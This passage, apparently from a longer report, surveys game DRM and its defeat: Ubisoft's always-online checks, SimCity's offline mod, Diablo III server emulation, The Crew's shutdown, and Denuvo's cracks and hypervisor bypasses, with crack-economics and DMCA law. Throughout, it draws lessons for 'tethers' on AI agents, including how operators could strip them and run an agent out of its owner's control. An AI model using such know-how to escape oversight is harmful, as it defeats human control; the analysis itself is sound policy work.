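The French publisher Ubisoft took the opposite approach. In March 2010 it released two PC games, the submarine simulator Silent Hunter 5 and the adventure game Assassin's Creed II, that had to stay in constant contact with its servers. If the connection dropped, the game stopped, and the player could lose any progress since the last save.

A cracker can remove a heartbeat like this just as they can remove a one-time check, but Assassin's Creed II also needed data from the server to continue. Its story is divided into chapters called memory blocks. Slashdot's *Ubisoft's DRM Cracked* reported that people who tried the first crack could start the game but could not get past a certain block, and Tom's Hardware's *Ubisoft's DRM Currently Winning Against Pirates* reported that the game kept returning them to the menu.

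The crackers and Ubisoft gave conflicting accounts of Silent Hunter 5. TechSpot reported that a cracked copy was online on the first day of sales. GamesIndustry.biz explained that the group responsible had replaced the game's main program file with an altered one. The group said players only had to turn off their internet connection or avoid Ubisoft's launcher to run the game without DRM. Ubisoft said reports that the game had been cracked were false. It said a pirated version might look complete at start-up, but anyone who played it would find that it was not.

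Players who had tried the copy also disagreed. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Unsilent Hunter* found some forum comments saying that it stopped after the first mission and others saying that it did not. TechSpot thought Ubisoft's statement was partly true. The protection on Silent Hunter 5 lasted less than a day if the crackers were right, but was still working nearly a week later if Ubisoft was right to repeat that no valid crack of either game existed. The two sides may also have defined "cracked" differently, with the crackers counting any copy without the licence check and Ubisoft counting only a copy that somebody could finish.

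### How players recovered the missing data

The missing data for Assassin's Creed II seems to have come from people who had bought the game. According to a reader's comment on Slashdot (2010), a community of players logged "values" from Ubisoft's server in a database and added some fake ones as trackers, and a cracking group called Skidrow later took the database and presented it as its own work. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it fits the way the first cracks failed.

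Logging works when the server sends every player the same data. Encryption does not prevent it, because the game on the player's own computer has to decrypt the data to use it. The only difficulty is collecting all the data, which gets easier as more players record it. Suppose a game fetches 500 fixed values, and each player's recording contains a random half of them (both figures are invented). The chance that $n$ players have the full set between them is $(1-0.5^n)^{500}$, which is 61% for ten players and 98% for fifteen.

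Once the set is complete, an attacker can put it in a server emulator or build it into a crack. People tried both with Ubisoft's games. Softpedia's *Crackers ask the company to focus on games in the future* mentions a server emulator from March 2010 that was buggy, possibly because it lacked some of the values. In April, Skidrow released a crack that removed the need for a connection. The group said the crack had taken weeks of work, and Tom's Hardware's *Ubisoft's DRM for Assassin's Creed II is Cracked* reported its statement that nobody should compare it with the emulators. Skidrow could still have used the community's database, since the game needed the same data whether it came from a false server or from a file.

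The columnist Shamus (2010), in *Experienced Points*, estimated that the system lasted about six weeks before it was cracked. This was a real gain for a publisher over Spore's one day, because games sell best just after release. Shamus argued that a better design could have kept pirates away for months. The usual design, in which the program sends a request and the server responds, is fairly easy to reverse engineer because anyone watching the traffic can match each request to its response. A server that computes its responses from the player's actions is much harder to copy from recordings.

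### The outage of March 2010

The same dependence on the server shut out paying customers within days of release. On Sunday 7 March 2010, many people who tried to start either game could not. According to Game Developer, Ubisoft first blamed "exceptional demand" and then an attack on its servers. In a statement quoted by The Escapist, the company said that service was limited from 2:30 pm to 9 pm Paris time, that 95% of players were unaffected, and that anyone already playing could continue. *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable* (Martin, 2010) reported a longer failure of about ten hours. Soon afterwards, Ubisoft announced another attack and said it was happy that both games were withstanding the crackers, in an update carried in Shacknews' *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some*.

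Ubisoft's games would not run when its servers were unreachable, whereas Windows Genuine Advantage accepted every copy in that situation. Ubisoft's rule lets anyone who can flood a server with traffic stop thousands of players from playing. A tether that stops AI agents when they lose their connection would likewise let an attacker halt a company's agents without breaking into anything.

Routine maintenance had the same effect. When Ubisoft later moved some of its servers, TechPowerUp reported that The Settlers 7, Heroes 6 and HAWX 2 would be unplayable during the work. One reader who had planned to play Heroes 6 wondered about looking for a crack to use a game they had paid for.

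### SimCity and a claim about server calculations

In March 2013 EA's studio Maxis released a new SimCity, in which each player builds a city in a region shared with other cities. The game needed a constant connection, and overloaded servers kept many buyers out in the first days. Maxis's general manager, Lucy Bradshaw, defended the requirement by saying the servers did "a significant amount of the calculations". If so, the servers ran part of the game as well as checking the licence, and no change to the program on the player's computer could replace them.

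A source inside Maxis contradicted this. According to GameSpot's *SimCity servers aren't required, offline mode possible*, the source said the servers passed messages between players and cities and stored saved games, but did none of the computing for the city itself. PC Gamer's *SimCity tested* describes what happened when a player cut the connection. The game displayed a warning but kept simulating the city normally for about 20 minutes, then ejected the player. PC Gamer concluded that the player's computer was running the city, and that Bradshaw was probably referring to the regional data that cities share.

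The 20-minute limit was therefore a grace period enforced by code on the player's machine. Nine days after the American release, *SimCity Modded For Offline Play* (Kato, 2013) reported that a modder called UKAzzer had removed the limit using a debug mode the developers had left in the game. The modified game ran offline indefinitely. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Modder Runs SimCity Offline, Maxis Remains Silent*, players could even build outside the city limits, but they had to reconnect to save. UKAzzer then examined the data the game exchanged with EA's servers and told Rock Paper Shotgun that an ordinary PC could do all the servers' calculations, even for a whole region with one player.

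Maxis released an official offline mode in March 2014. Its lead engineer, Simon Fox, wrote that the team had to rewrite "core parts of the game", as Stevivor reported. The original program regularly requested the state of the region from the servers, including its workers and trade, and needed this data to keep the simulation going. Maxis had written that system in Java and had to rewrite it in C++ so that it could run on the player's computer.

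SimCity did rely on EA's servers for a small function, but Bradshaw exaggerated it. Even with a genuine copy, UKAzzer could not save a game without EA. Someone who had not paid would also have had to get past the login and write substitutes for the saving and regional systems. But UKAzzer, working alone, produced a modification in little more than a week that showed most of the game did not need the connection.

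### Diablo III, where the server ran the game

Blizzard Entertainment's Diablo III, released for PC in May 2012, is a much purer example of a game that runs essential functions on a server. The player fights monsters and collects the items they drop. The program on the PC draws the scene and sends the player's commands to Blizzard's server, which controls the monsters, calculates damage and chooses the items, even when someone plays alone. Blizzard had reasons other than piracy for this design. It planned a marketplace for selling items for real money, which opened about a month after the game's release, and players who controlled the rules on their own machines could have made valuable items for themselves.

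A crack that removed the login would leave the player in a world where nothing happens. Recordings of server responses help less than they did with Assassin's Creed II, because the responses depend on what the player does and on chance. An emulator's developer has to write the game's rules and estimate the numbers in them, such as drop rates, from observation. An item that drops once in 10,000 kills will appear about ten times in 100,000 recorded kills, which gives only a rough estimate of its drop rate.

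Volunteers began writing a substitute server in 2011, using a test version of the game, but for years players could do little with it. About ten years after the game's release, a later open-source project could run the story and several other parts of the game, but it had faults and gaps and worked only with particular versions of Blizzard's program. Leaked server software would make this work unnecessary. A reader in the Slashdot discussion of Ubisoft's system claimed that most private servers for online role-playing games started with a leak by an employee. That is probably too strong, since volunteers have written many such servers themselves, but a leak is an obvious danger for any function kept on a server.

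Blizzard's console versions of Diablo III, which it began releasing in 2013, can run without a connection, so they must contain the rules that the PC version lacks. The protection therefore covered only the PC version. About sixteen months after the PC release, anyone who could run copied games on a modified console could get the complete game. Similarly, running an AI model only on its developer's servers protects it only as long as no full copy is available elsewhere.

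It is hard to say how much of Diablo III's long resistance to cracking came from its design. The game cost little by the time the emulators became usable, and people who wanted to play with friends had good reason to use Blizzard's server. Both would have reduced the number of skilled people willing to spend years on a replacement server. The design also caused problems for Blizzard's customers, many of whom couldn't log in at all on the first night because the servers were overloaded.

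### The Crew and the loss of lawful copies

A publisher that holds part of a game on its servers has to keep those servers running for as long as customers want to play. Ubisoft's racing game The Crew, released in 2014, needed a connection even to play alone. Ubisoft withdrew it from sale in December 2023 and shut down the servers at the end of March 2024. This left about 12 million copies unplayable, according to TechSpot's *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent* (2026).

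Closing a server hurts people with unmodified copies most. A cracked copy of Assassin's Creed II will run even if Ubisoft no longer exists, but a lawful copy of a game that must contact a server stops working when that server closes, unless the publisher releases a final update. Ubisoft released no such update for The Crew, but in September 2025 fans made the game playable again by releasing a server emulator, without Ubisoft's help.

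Designers of tethers should expect the same thing. If the supplier of an AI agent goes bankrupt, a tether may stop every copy, including those that firms have paid for and depend on. Regulators will sometimes want this, because nobody is left to answer for the agent's actions. But the firms would then have a legitimate reason to hire someone to restore the agent, and an anonymous operator could use the same method. A rule that let a successor or a public body take over the tether would remove much of the demand for such work.

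The Crew's closure prompted the YouTuber Ross Scott to start Stop Killing Games, a campaign for laws requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) reports that the campaign's petition to the European Union gathered more than 1.29 million signatures. On 16 June 2026 the European Commission replied that it could not propose such a requirement because this "would not be proportionate", according to *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Commission offered instead to discuss better industry standards with publishers and consumers by the end of 2026, which may lead to a code of conduct, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). TechSpot reported that the Commission had met Ubisoft and industry lobbyists in private two weeks before its decision.

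American legislators have tried several versions of the same idea:

| Proposal | What the publisher would have to provide | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, Protect Our Games Act | 60 days' notice, and then an offline mode, support for community servers or a full refund | Failed in a state Senate committee in June |
| Pennsylvania | An offline mode, a patch for independent servers or a refund of at least 25% | Proposed in September |
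| US Congress, Power to the Players Act | An offline mode before the servers close, under rules that treat a purchase as ownership | Announced in October |

The California bill came closest, but fell three votes short. *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* (Holt, 2026) describes the defeat as a setback for at least that session. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents publishers, had called the bill's requirements technically "unworkable". SimCity partly supports that objection, because Maxis had to rewrite important parts of the game to make it run offline, but it also suggests that the work is much easier if a studio plans for it from the start. The Pennsylvania proposal would let a publisher avoid this work by paying a partial refund (Morales, 2026, *Proposed Pennsylvania law targets publishers that kill digital games*).

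These bills would require publishers to provide, when they stop supporting a game, roughly what a server emulator provides now. A law requiring tethers would do the opposite, by requiring programs that cannot keep running without their owners. The law can serve both aims only if it clearly distinguishes products that buyers should be able to keep using from agents that somebody must supervise.

In Europe the campaign has turned to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Its main provisions for games cover loot boxes (paid random rewards), in-game currencies and purchases by children. *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (The Scottish Games Network, 2026) lists no provision on closing servers. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the campaign will ask members of the European Parliament to add rules for the end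 of an online game's life. If the act passes with such rules, they would apply in all 27 member states after a delay that the draft reportedly sets at twelve months.

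## Denuvo, 2014 to 2026

Denuvo is an anti-tamper product that publishers add to PC games to guard the licence check of a store such as Steam. An Austrian company of the same name makes it, and the digital security firm Irdeto bought that company in early 2018. A single-player game with Denuvo is complete on the buyer's computer, so a cracker who removes the protection has the whole game. Denuvo still kept many games uncracked for months and some for more than a year. But in early 2026, pirated copies of new Denuvo games began to appear within hours of release.

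Publishers valued the protection because it delayed cracks, as HotHardware notes. A big game earns much of its money in its first weeks on sale, so the protection did not need to last for ever.

### How Denuvo ties a game to one machine

The first time a player starts the game, it sends Denuvo's server details of the computer, such as the type of processor, and proof from the store that the player's account owns the game. The server replies with a ticket, a block of data made for that one machine, and the game stores the ticket on disk.

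In Google's Android service, all the cryptography led to one choice between `allow` and `dontAllow`. Denuvo avoids having a single decision like this. Certain functions in the game need particular numbers, which they compute during play from the ticket and from details they read off the machine. If the machine doesn't match the ticket, the numbers are wrong and the game crashes or misbehaves. Copying the ticket to a friend's computer therefore won't make the game work there, and a cracker can't just find the check that rejects invalid tickets and change its result.

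Denuvo also spreads this code widely. Antipov's *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* describes hundreds of checks, along with false branches that waste an analyst's time. A cracker has to handle every check, because missing one can stop the game many hours in. Suppose a game has 300 checks and a cracker handles each one correctly 99% of the time (both figures are invented). The chance of getting all 300 right is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. At 99.9% accuracy the chance is 74%, so small improvements in a cracker's tools can make a large difference.

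Another layer of protection hides what the code does. An ordinary program consists of instructions that the processor can run directly, and analysts have good tools for reading them. Denuvo translates some of the game's functions into its own instructions, which no processor can run directly, and adds an interpreter, called a virtual machine, to carry them out. An analyst must first work out what these instructions mean, and Denuvo's maker can change them between versions. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* says that Denuvo added VMProtect, a commercial tool of this kind, around 2018.

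An interpreter needs many real instructions to carry out each private one, so it slows down whatever it runs. Developers must therefore choose carefully which functions to protect, often in the rushed last months of a project, and Tom's Hardware warns that a poor choice can undo weeks of work on a game's speed. Denuvo denies that its product affects performance. Outlook Respawn reports that when players compared the two, a cracked copy ran more smoothly than the one on sale, but these informal tests are weak evidence about Denuvo games in general.

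Until 2026, players rarely noticed the server. An activation normally lasted until the player changed the computer's hardware or software, and then the game had to contact Denuvo for a new ticket. Denuvo also limited the number of activations. A player could play offline for months, but could not install the game on a new PC if Denuvo's servers had closed.

### How long the protection lasted

Denuvo's survival times rose and fell several times, as its makers released new versions and crackers learned to defeat them.

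| Period | Usual time before a pirated copy appeared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month | Dragon Age: Inquisition, released in November, had a crack in December |
| 2015–2016 | Many months | Rise of the Tomb Raider, released in January 2016, had no crack until August |
| 2017 | Days, and by autumn hours | Resident Evil 7 lasted five days in January; Middle-earth: Shadow of War lasted less than a day in October |
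| 2018–2019 | Weeks or months, then less | Far Cry 5, released in March 2018, had a crack in April |
| 2020–2025 | Most games stayed uncracked | Black Myth: Wukong, released in August 2024, lasted about a year and a half |
| 2026 | Hours | Resident Evil Requiem lasted about an hour in February |

Most games at the time were cracked almost at once, so even the first month of protection was remarkable. The Chinese group 3DM made the first Denuvo crack but then struggled with later games. Kotaku Australia reported that Denuvo as a whole remained uncracked despite the efforts of the group and its leader, known as Bird Sister. In January 2016 she predicted that in two years there might be no free games left to play.

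She was proved wrong within the two years. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2016 version was immune for about a year and a half, though crackers broke a few games during that time. Crackers caught up in 2017, and by October they were cracking some games on the first day (Schneier on Security, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, 2017).

Denuvo responded with new versions. According to TechPowerUp, when the Italian group CPY defeated version 4.8, then thought to be the newest, the company already had a replacement ready and had updated a game already on sale, Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite, without announcing it. Crackers again needed weeks or months for each title until they worked out the new design in 2019, after which Denuvo improved it again.

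From 2020 to 2025 very few people worked on cracking Denuvo. Tom's Hardware counts only two, Empress and later voices38, and attributes the shortage to the rare mix of skill, stubbornness and free time that the job takes. It is hard to tell how much of Denuvo's success in these years came from a better product, because a lock also lasts longer when fewer people attack it, as the earlier calculation of attacker numbers showed.

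Crackers broke some Denuvo games within weeks of launch in 2017, although Outlook Respawn calls this unheard of before 2026. Its description is roughly true of the early 2020s. Denuvo would have seemed nearly unbreakable in 2016 and useless by late 2017. If a tether for AI agents goes unbroken for its first two years, that may be only because no capable attacker has tried hard yet.

### A layer beneath Windows

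In December 2025 a collective called MKDev released a proof of concept for a different kind of attack. It worked on one game, Persona 5 Royal. MKDev published an explanation of the method, and others soon applied it to more games. The most productive was a group called DenuvOwO.

The method runs a hypervisor beneath Windows on the player's PC. A hypervisor is software that controls what the operating system can read from the hardware. When Denuvo's code tries to read details of the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the request and supplies the expected answer. The code then computes the right numbers, and the game runs normally.

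This is a bypass rather than a crack because Denuvo's code stays in the game, unaltered and still running. Denuvo's makers hid and scattered the checks to stop people removing them, which does little against someone who leaves them in place. The bypass exploits the last of the four weak points described at the start, the machine's report about itself. Denuvo's makers had tied the game very tightly to that report, but the computer's owner still controlled its contents.

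Denuvo runs as an ordinary program, with fewer privileges than Windows, while a hypervisor has more. Denuvo therefore gets all its information through a layer its opponent controls, which makes the hypervisor hard to detect. Kirigiri, who releases bypassed games, has argued from the difference in privileges that Denuvo will never be able to detect the method properly. That is probably too strong, since a hypervisor can leave traces, such as small delays.

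Bypasses are also much easier to make than cracks, according to TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*. A cracker has to deal with hundreds of places in each new game, whereas much of a working hypervisor can be reused for the next. Borderlands 4 was the first major release to be bypassed. Resident Evil Requiem was bypassed about an hour after it went on sale in February 2026, and Crimson Desert on its first day in March. At one point DenuvOwO was releasing dozens of games a day, according to TechSpot.

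PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported that a fully playable copy of Capcom's Pragmata appeared online in April, two days before the game's official release. Later that month, Reddit users who track Denuvo removed the last game from their list of unbroken games. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* presented this as the culmination of the long contest. Most of these games had only a bypass, so the headline's "cracked" is imprecise, and the list excluded virtual-reality games.

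### What the bypass cost its users

Windows has defences against malware that tries to take control beneath it. To use the early bypasses, a player had to switch off several of these defences. They included Secure Boot, which stops a PC from starting with unapproved software, and the rule that Windows loads only drivers (programs that work closely with the hardware) signed by their makers. The player also had to turn off Microsoft's own hypervisor, which helps protect the core of Windows from tampering.

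The player then had to give complete control of the computer to a program written by anonymous strangers. Even if they were honest, a mistake in their code could give a criminal the same control, and an attack at that level is very hard to detect. Tom's Hardware thought that if the bypasses became popular, hundreds of thousands of PCs could be left with their protections switched off. The bypasses' makers told users to switch them back on after playing, but Tom's Hardware doubted that many would. Some users also had crashes, mostly on older Intel processors.

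Repackers, who compress and redistribute pirated games, were wary of the bypasses and at first refused to carry them. They began carrying them once a later version no longer required users to disable Secure Boot, but they labelled the games clearly. By late April, users still had to keep Microsoft's memory protection off during play, but they now had to turn off the driver rule only briefly.

Many people will run a modified game file, but fewer will weaken the security of the computer that holds their passwords and photographs. A bypass did less damage than Biddle and colleagues' argument would predict for a crack, because every user still had to take that risk. The risk may not deter an operator who wants to run an AI agent without its tether, because the agent can run on a separate machine that holds nothing else of value.

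### The full cracks by voices38

While the bypasses got most of the attention, voices38 kept making traditional cracks, which run on an ordinary PC with all its defences on. In the notes to a March 2026 release, voices38 offered to free players from their "hypervisor prison" (quoted in German in Sobiraj, 2026, *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*).

By late April 2026, voices38 had removed Denuvo from Resident Evil Requiem, about two months after the game's release. Black Myth: Wukong had also been cracked after about a year and a half, according to a headline linked by PC Guru's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026). Some articles from early 2026, including Tom's Hardware's history of Denuvo, are therefore out of date in saying that nobody had fully cracked a recent version, though the Tom's Hardware history also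 mentions that voices38 had cracked Doom: The Dark Ages, a game from 2025.

Cracks then came more quickly. On 5 September voices38 released cracks for five games at once, including Star Wars Outlaws and Persona 3 Reload. When Denuvo sued voices38 later that month, its complaint listed 26 games, from FIFA 20 to that year's 007 First Light. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reported that the list was already out of date when Denuvo filed it. Releases continued after the lawsuit. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* records cracks of Atomfall in October and Phantom Blade Zero in November.

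PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* reports the repacker FitGirl's count of cracked games from 14 October 2025 to 4 August 2026. Its headline gives 33 games and its summary 39. The headline also gives an average of nine to ten days per crack, without explaining the figure. It is probably close to the average gap between releases, since 294 days divided by 33 games is 8.9. It doesn't mean that a new game typically went uncracked for nine days, because many of the games were years old.

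Sobiraj attributes much of the speed to tools that voices38 wrote and keeps adapting to different generations of Denuvo. An older tool made Anno 1800 crash on some computers, so voices38 had to issue a corrected version. Sobiraj thinks voices38 now tests cracks on a range of machines bought with donations. Sobiraj also thinks most of the work is still manual, and considers a program that could crack a game from start to finish by itself totally unrealistic. That may soon change, because AI agents already read small compiled programs well.

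Hardly anyone else was cracking Denuvo. Sobiraj found one other group, RUNE, active in the same weeks, but it had released only games from which the publisher had recently removed Denuvo. In less than a year, voices38, one capable person with improving tools, cracked dozens of games, including several that nobody else had cracked since their release. This is good evidence that a shortage of attackers had protected Denuvo in the early 2020s.

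### Irdeto's countermeasures

At the end of March 2026, Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, said the company was already working on updated versions for the affected games and that the updates would not reduce performance. Irdeto also ruled out moving Denuvo beneath Windows to counter the hypervisor at that level. Paying customers would have had to give a game the kind of access that made the bypass dangerous.

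The first results were modest. TechSpot reported that the Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection seemed to have stronger protection, because DenuvOwO took a few days to bypass it rather than a few hours. Pragmata's protection was then bypassed before the game went on sale.

A stronger measure appeared in late April. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* reports that Andreh, one of the bypass's developers, noticed that several games from the publisher 2K, including NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns, now had to contact Denuvo every 14 days. Their tickets now expired after that time, and a game would not start until it had fetched a new one.

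This worked, at least at first. Hitmarker's *Denuvo reportedly adds mandatory 14-day online checks* says that the bypass stopped working on the affected games. According to Tom's Hardware, the bypass could not imitate the check because the game had to send a request to Denuvo's servers and receive a response. That can't be the whole reason, since Assassin's Creed II also relied on requests and responses, and players built a substitute for its server. Denuvo's check is probably harder to imitate because its server creates a new ticket each time, for one machine and a limited period, using secrets that never leave the server. Someone could still remove the new check from the game, but that would take a full crack.

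All three games already had a bypass or a crack when the update added the check, so anyone with a working pirated copy could keep it by declining the update. The burden fell mainly on paying customers, who could no longer play after two weeks offline or if Denuvo's servers failed for long enough. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) objected that 2K had changed the terms of a product people had already bought. It also reported complaints that neither the store pages nor the licence agreements mentioned the change.

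The check could be much more useful for a new game, because there would be no earlier copy to fall back on. It is unclear how widely publishers adopted it or how long it blocked the bypass. None of the three 2K games is among the 26 in Denuvo's complaint against voices38, but this is weak evidence of the check's strength, because the basketball games are annual products with a large online component and a cracker may have preferred to work on something else. DenuvOwO announced that it was stopping in September 2026, but *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) links this to Irdeto's legal action, not to a technical defeat.

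The episode suggests how a designer should choose the length of a lease. Windows gives a firm's PC 180 days, Ubisoft gave its players no time, and Denuvo settled on 14 days. A shorter lease limits how long a false report about the machine remains useful, but it also locks out more honest users when something goes wrong. Someone who can remove the check from the program can ignore the lease, whatever its length.

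### What the delay was worth

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study of Denuvo in *Entertainment Computing* by William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, Volckmann analysed 86 games that used Denuvo on Steam between 2014 and 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann used the numbers of Steam reviews and players as proxies for sales. Most pirates appear in neither count, because a user needs the game in their Steam account to review it.

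Volckmann compared cracked games with similar games whose protection was still intact. Publishers lost about 20% of their revenue if a crack appeared in the first week, about 5% if it appeared after six weeks, and almost nothing if it appeared after twelve. Volckmann concluded that "there is little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

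The loss might shrink so fast because most of a game's revenue comes early. Suppose a crack removes a fifth of all sales from the day it appears, so that the loss is a fifth of the revenue still to come. If a crack after six weeks causes a 5% loss, a quarter of the revenue was still to come at that point. If sales also fall by the same percentage each week, the loss from a crack after $t$ weeks is $20\% \times 0.25^{t/6}$.

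| Crack appears | Revenue still to come | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 100% | 20% |
| After 2 weeks | 63% | 13% |
| After 4 weeks | 40% | 8% |
| After 6 weeks | 25% | 5% |
| After 12 weeks | 6% | 1% |

The last row agrees with Volckmann's finding that almost nothing is left to lose after twelve weeks, though it was not an input to the model. Because most sales happen early, this pattern would appear even if piracy stayed just as attractive over time. For a game that would earn $50 million (an invented figure), protection that lasted six weeks would save $7.5 million, and another six weeks would save less than $2 million more.

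Press reports give different averages from the study. Slashdot says that publishers lose 19% on average when crackers break the protection. heise online's *Games* gives a mean loss of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks. Notebookcheck gives a mean of 20% when the crack comes soon after release, which PCGamesN reports as "up to" 20%.

Most of these figures can be reconciled. The 20% in most headlines is an average for games cracked very early, so some games must have lost more. The 15% and 20% reported by heise online are the mean and median for the same set of games. A mean below the median usually indicates that a few games lost much less than the rest. The 19% can't be an average over cracks at all dates, because cracks after six weeks cost only 5% and many games went uncracked for longer than that. It is so close to the first-week figure that it probably describes the same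 early cracks, calculated or rounded differently. For a publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo, 20% is the figure for a crack at launch, and the average loss across all games is lower.

### Whether crack dates are random

Nobody can observe how much a cracked game would have earned if it had stayed protected. Volckmann therefore set out to "exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", as TweakTown quotes the paper. If chance decides which games are cracked early, they are otherwise similar to games cracked late, and any difference in sales is probably due to piracy. But the comparison may partly measure differences between the games if crackers pick certain kinds first.

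Volckmann looked for characteristics of a game that predicted a quick crack and, TechSpot reports, found none. Notebookcheck describes the crack dates as random, but only among games that cracking groups are interested in.

One reason to doubt the results is that the time a Denuvo game went uncracked depended heavily on its release date and little on luck. A game released in early 2016 was likely to last for months, while one released in October 2017 might not last a day. This would distort the results if the games of autumn 2017 also sold differently for other reasons, such as competition between several big titles before Christmas. Comparing only games that used the same version of Denuvo would reduce the problem, but with 86 games over nine years, each group would be small.

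The other is that crackers choose their targets. This matters most from 2020, when one person's preferences could determine which games were cracked. Even if piracy affected neither game, a heavily advertised sequel might lose half its sales in the second week while a game that spreads by word of mouth lost only a fifth. If the cracker chose the sequel because everyone was asking for it, its steeper decline would look like damage from the crack, and the study would overstate the loss. But crackers might also prefer games that stay popular for a long time, and then the study would understate it.

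The proxies also add some uncertainty. Review counts track copies sold but not their price, so they miss the effect of discounts, which publishers may well offer after a crack appears. Player counts include many people who bought the game weeks earlier.

These problems make the exact figure of 20% uncertain. They cast less doubt on the finding that early cracks cost much more than late ones, because that would be true of almost any sales pattern in which most sales come early. The estimate also applies only to games whose publishers chose to pay for Denuvo. These games probably have the most to lose from piracy, so a small studio should not expect to gain a fifth more revenue by adding it.

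All 86 games also date from before the hypervisor bypass, when a pirate could usually just download a cracked game and start it. Someone who must first weaken their PC's security is more likely to give up and buy the game, or do without it. The one-hour bypass of Resident Evil Requiem therefore probably cost Capcom less than a clean crack at the same time would have, though how much less is unknown.

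Many publishers already treat Denuvo as temporary. Capcom later removed it from Resident Evil Village and Monster Hunter: World, and Square Enix from NieR: Automata, according to Tom's Hardware. The publisher of 007 First Light removed it in 2026, within months of launch. Some of these removals followed a crack or complaints from players. Removing Denuvo may also save publishers money, since it reportedly charges by the month or by the activation.

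A publisher can remove Denuvo after three months because by then it has collected most of the money. A regulator who requires a tether on AI agents would need it to last longer, because an agent that escapes its owner's control in its second year could do as much harm as one that escapes in its first week, or more if it has become more capable by then. A six-week delay might save a game publisher millions, but it would help the regulator little unless someone used the time to find the agent or limit what it could reach.

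## Laws against cracking and the voices38 lawsuit

When DRM is cracked, its maker can still sue the crackers. Denuvo sued voices38 in California in September 2026. Van der Sar believes this was the company's first lawsuit against a cracker in an American court. Denuvo relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to back the technical locks on copyrighted works with legal penalties.

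### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 bans the act of breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or distributing tools designed mainly to break those locks or locks that restrict copying. Congress did not ban the act of breaking a lock that restricts copying, because anyone who then copies the work unlawfully is already infringing copyright.

According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal statutes, breaking a lock here means bypassing, removing or disabling it without the copyright owner's permission. This appears to cover the hypervisor bypasses as well as the cracks, even though a bypass leaves Denuvo's code in place.

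Copyright infringement means copying, changing or distributing a work without permission, and generally only the owner of the rights can sue for it. A section 1201 claim doesn't require infringement, according to the legal treatise *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, so a buyer could break the law by removing the lock from a game they had paid for, even if they never shared it. The statute, as published by GovInfo, also lets "any person injured by a violation" sue, not just the owner of the rights. Denuvo owns none of the 26 games in its complaint, and none of their publishers joined the case. Denuvo argued that the cracks hurt its own business of selling protection.

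According to PolicyRisk, a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool, and up to three times as much if someone breaks the law again within three years of a judgment. If each of the 26 cracks counted as one act, voices38 would owe between $5,200 and $65,000, which is little compared with the sales of a big game. But American courts have multiplied the damages by the number of downloads in some cases about cheating software. At the minimum rate, a hypothetical 100,000 downloads would come to $20 million.

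Breaking the same law is a crime only if the person does it wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Voices38 gives the cracks away but accepts cryptocurrency donations. A prosecutor might argue that the donations are financial gain, though this is an inference and nobody has announced a prosecution.

### Exemptions, and the rules in Europe

The statute permanently exempts some kinds of security testing, encryption research and reverse engineering. It also allows temporary exemptions, through a process set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Every three years, officials can exempt a class of works if the ban is likely to stop people from using those works lawfully.

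IT Law Wiki's *DMCA Exemptions to the Prohibition on Circumvention* points out that these temporary exemptions cover the person who breaks the lock but not anyone who supplies a tool for it. Each exempt user must therefore work out how to break the lock themselves. The restriction on tools is an attempt to prevent the situation Biddle and colleagues described, in which one expert breaks a lock and everyone else benefits.

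One exemption, from 2015, covers games whose publishers have closed their authentication servers. Owners may modify such a game to play it on their own machines, but only if it can run without content that was stored on the publisher's server. Silent Hunter 5 might qualify if Ubisoft closed its servers, but Diablo III on PC would not. Officials could create a similar exemption for AI agents whose supplier has gone bankrupt, though it would probably also exclude agents that need content stored on the supplier's server.

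In the European Union, a 2001 copyright directive requires member states to act against both circumvention and the tools for it. A separate, narrower directive on computer programs is aimed at people who distribute circumvention tools or hold them for commercial purposes. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Nintendo, that video games fall under the broader directive because they contain pictures and sound as well as code. An AI agent is mostly code, so the narrower directive would probably apply to it, although no court has decided this.

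### Two early prosecutions

In December 2001, police in six countries raided groups that cracked and distributed software, in what was called Operation Buccaneer. Their main target was DrinkOrDie, a well-organised international group. American prosecutors charged its members with conspiracy to infringe copyright rather than with violating section 1201. One of its leaders, John Sankus, received 46 months in prison.

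Another DrinkOrDie leader, Hew Griffiths, lived in Australia and had never been to the United States. He fought extradition for years but lost, and in 2007 an American court sentenced him to 51 months in prison. The raids ended DrinkOrDie, but other groups kept cracking software, including Spore, which was cracked quickly in 2008.

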